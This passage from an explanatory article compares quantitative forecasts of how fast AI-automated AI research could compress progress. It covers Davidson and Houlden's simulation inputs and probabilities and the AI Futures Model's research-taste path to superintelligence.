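The median for λ, which also includes the penalty for fixed compute, is 0.3, so doubling AI labour makes research only 23% faster. With r at 1.2, each doubling initially takes 97% as long as the one before, so the acceleration is much weaker than in GovAI's calculation.

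The ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The effective compute used in training has grown about tenfold a year, so that distance equals 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. Software contributed half of that growth, so Davidson and Houlden count two years of software progress as one year of AI progress. The median distance of 11 years is then 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings.

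With every input at its median, r falls below 1 after about 15 doublings. The pace of progress peaks there, a third above its level just after the jump. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which amounts to 4.4 years of AI progress. The year would have brought 4 years of progress if the pace had stayed at eight times its old level, so nearly all the compression comes from the initial jump.

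Across all the random draws, the probabilities are as follows.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For scale, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were about three years apart. Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI research finds a fundamentally new approach, because that much progress would require about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement. Accounting for the time needed to retrain models changes the results by at most two percentage points.

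A version in which automation builds up over five years leaves the chance of three years' progress at about 59% but raises the chance of ten years' progress to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to their inputs. They gave this version a higher r and a more distant ceiling because it starts earlier, when more improvements are left.

### How far to trust the inputs

Only one of the simulation's main inputs, r, starts from a measured trend, and most of the adjustments to it are judgements. The initial speed-up depends on small surveys about a situation nobody has experienced, and the ceiling depends on several guesses multiplied together. Thousands of random draws show what those guesses imply, but they don't make the guesses more reliable. Davidson and Houlden say much the same, using the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation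 and single out the ceiling as especially uncertain.

They also say that the rule for how r falls could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the ceiling if later improvements need huge experiments, or they might hold up until the last tenfold gain. The rule matters a great deal in the median case, because r starts only slightly above 1 and a small fall would end the acceleration.

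The result for three years of progress is more robust than the result for ten. Even the nearest ceiling in the range is well over three years of progress away, and a moderately large jump is enough to produce three years of progress. In 40% of the draws, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years is impossible however strong the feedback is. The 18% for ten years therefore depends directly on the distance to the ceiling, which is the least certain input.

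### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the same period but measures progress by tracking research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding, then its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, and finally the AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The model defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best people at nearly every intellectual task is twice the best people's lead over the typical professional.

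By the third stage, faster coding adds little because there is too little compute to run all the experiments. The feedback has to come mainly from taste, with better models choosing better experiments, which lead to better models. As before, progress keeps accelerating only if this gain outpaces the rising difficulty of finding improvements. In the December 2025 version, with Eli Lifland's median inputs, a 1% gain in efficiency improves taste by about 0.25% but makes further gains about 0.32% harder. That is equivalent to an r of 0.79, so taste alone cannot keep progress accelerating.

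In this case, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last. One such doubling requires about a 16-fold gain in software efficiency, or four doublings, so each doubling of efficiency takes less than 5% longer than the one before. This is a much gentler slowdown than the 20% in the earlier table.

The inputs are uncertain enough that doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. Since 43% is more than 38%, some simulations reach superintelligence within three years even though taste alone would not make progress accelerate. One reason is that the AI Futures Model lets companies keep adding chips, while Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed.

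Lifland's own forecasts, 30% and 60%, were higher than the model's, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His adjustment for three years is large, so that forecast depends heavily on judgement as well as on the simulation.

The latest version, from August 2026, simulates the training of the leading model, so software improvements no longer take effect at once. AI Futures Project reports that this somewhat slows the path to superintelligence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that the model left out retraining time until recently, and warn that the model may omit similar delays that nobody has thought of. Halstead allows for this by giving a quarter of his simulations a minimum length of six months.

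Other changes work in the opposite direction. A forthcoming evaluation of research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much better the top researcher's taste is than the median one's from 3.7 times to 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also built the model, puts the first figure at 3, which is 30% above Lifland's. That gap is larger than the 27% increase that would have made the feedback from taste sustain itself in the December median case. The new forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows and that governments don't slow them down.

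AI Futures Project regards taste as a more natural measure than Davidson and Houlden's equivalent number of extra researchers. Taste also partly avoids the problem that AI research may need something other than more researchers of the same ability. But it is harder to measure. The model assumes that experiments keep improving with taste at the rate seen between typical researchers and the best ones, even for systems far beyond any human researcher, and there are no data on systems that capable.

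In the AI Futures Model, limits to intelligence rarely have much effect on when superintelligence arrives, because it usually comes well before AI reaches those limits. Ceilings matter more for Davidson and Houlden's question of how much progress fits into a year, because a ceiling directly limits that amount.

Neither model is much help in predicting when an explosion would begin. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one assumption about time horizons could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August version reduces this problem by also using revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up coders.

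### The jump, the threshold and the ceiling

A ceiling eventually stops growth whether or not r exceeds 1, so that threshold matters much less. The next table shows how much AI progress happens in the fastest year, calculated using Davidson and Houlden's formula with λ at 0.3 and the ceiling 11 years of progress away.

| Starting r | Twofold jump | Eightfold jump | 32-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
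| 0.9 | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 2.4 | 9.1 years | 10.3 years | 10.5 years |

Raising r from 0.9 to 1.2 crosses the threshold but has no dramatic effect. A 32-fold jump with r at 0.9 brings more than three times as much progress in the year as a twofold jump with r at 1.2. Near the threshold, each doubling takes only slightly more or less time than the one before, so the pace set by the jump lasts for most of the year.

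With r at 2.4, even a twofold jump leads to nine years of progress in the fastest year, because the feedback has time to build up before r falls below 1. The size of the jump then makes little difference, and the ceiling becomes the main limit. With an eightfold jump and a ceiling 11 years of progress away, the total is 10.3 years. Moving the ceiling to 6 years away cuts the total to 5.8, and moving it to 16 raises it to 14.7. With r at 1.2, the same two changes cut the total from 4.4 years to 3.4 and raise it to 5.2.

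It therefore makes little difference whether r is just above or just below 1, but it does matter whether r is close to 1 or far above it. If the true value is near 1, the wide error bars on r are less of a problem for forecasts of compressed progress than they seem. But the published ranges for r include both 0.9 and 2.4, so we can't tell from them whether the jump or the ceiling would matter more.

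The jump may also happen in stages. METR's estimate that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast suggests that part of the jump has happened, at least at one company. Later automation would then add a smaller jump to a faster starting pace, with fewer improvements left to find. Researchers can measure this speedup as it happens, but they have no comparable way to measure the ceiling.
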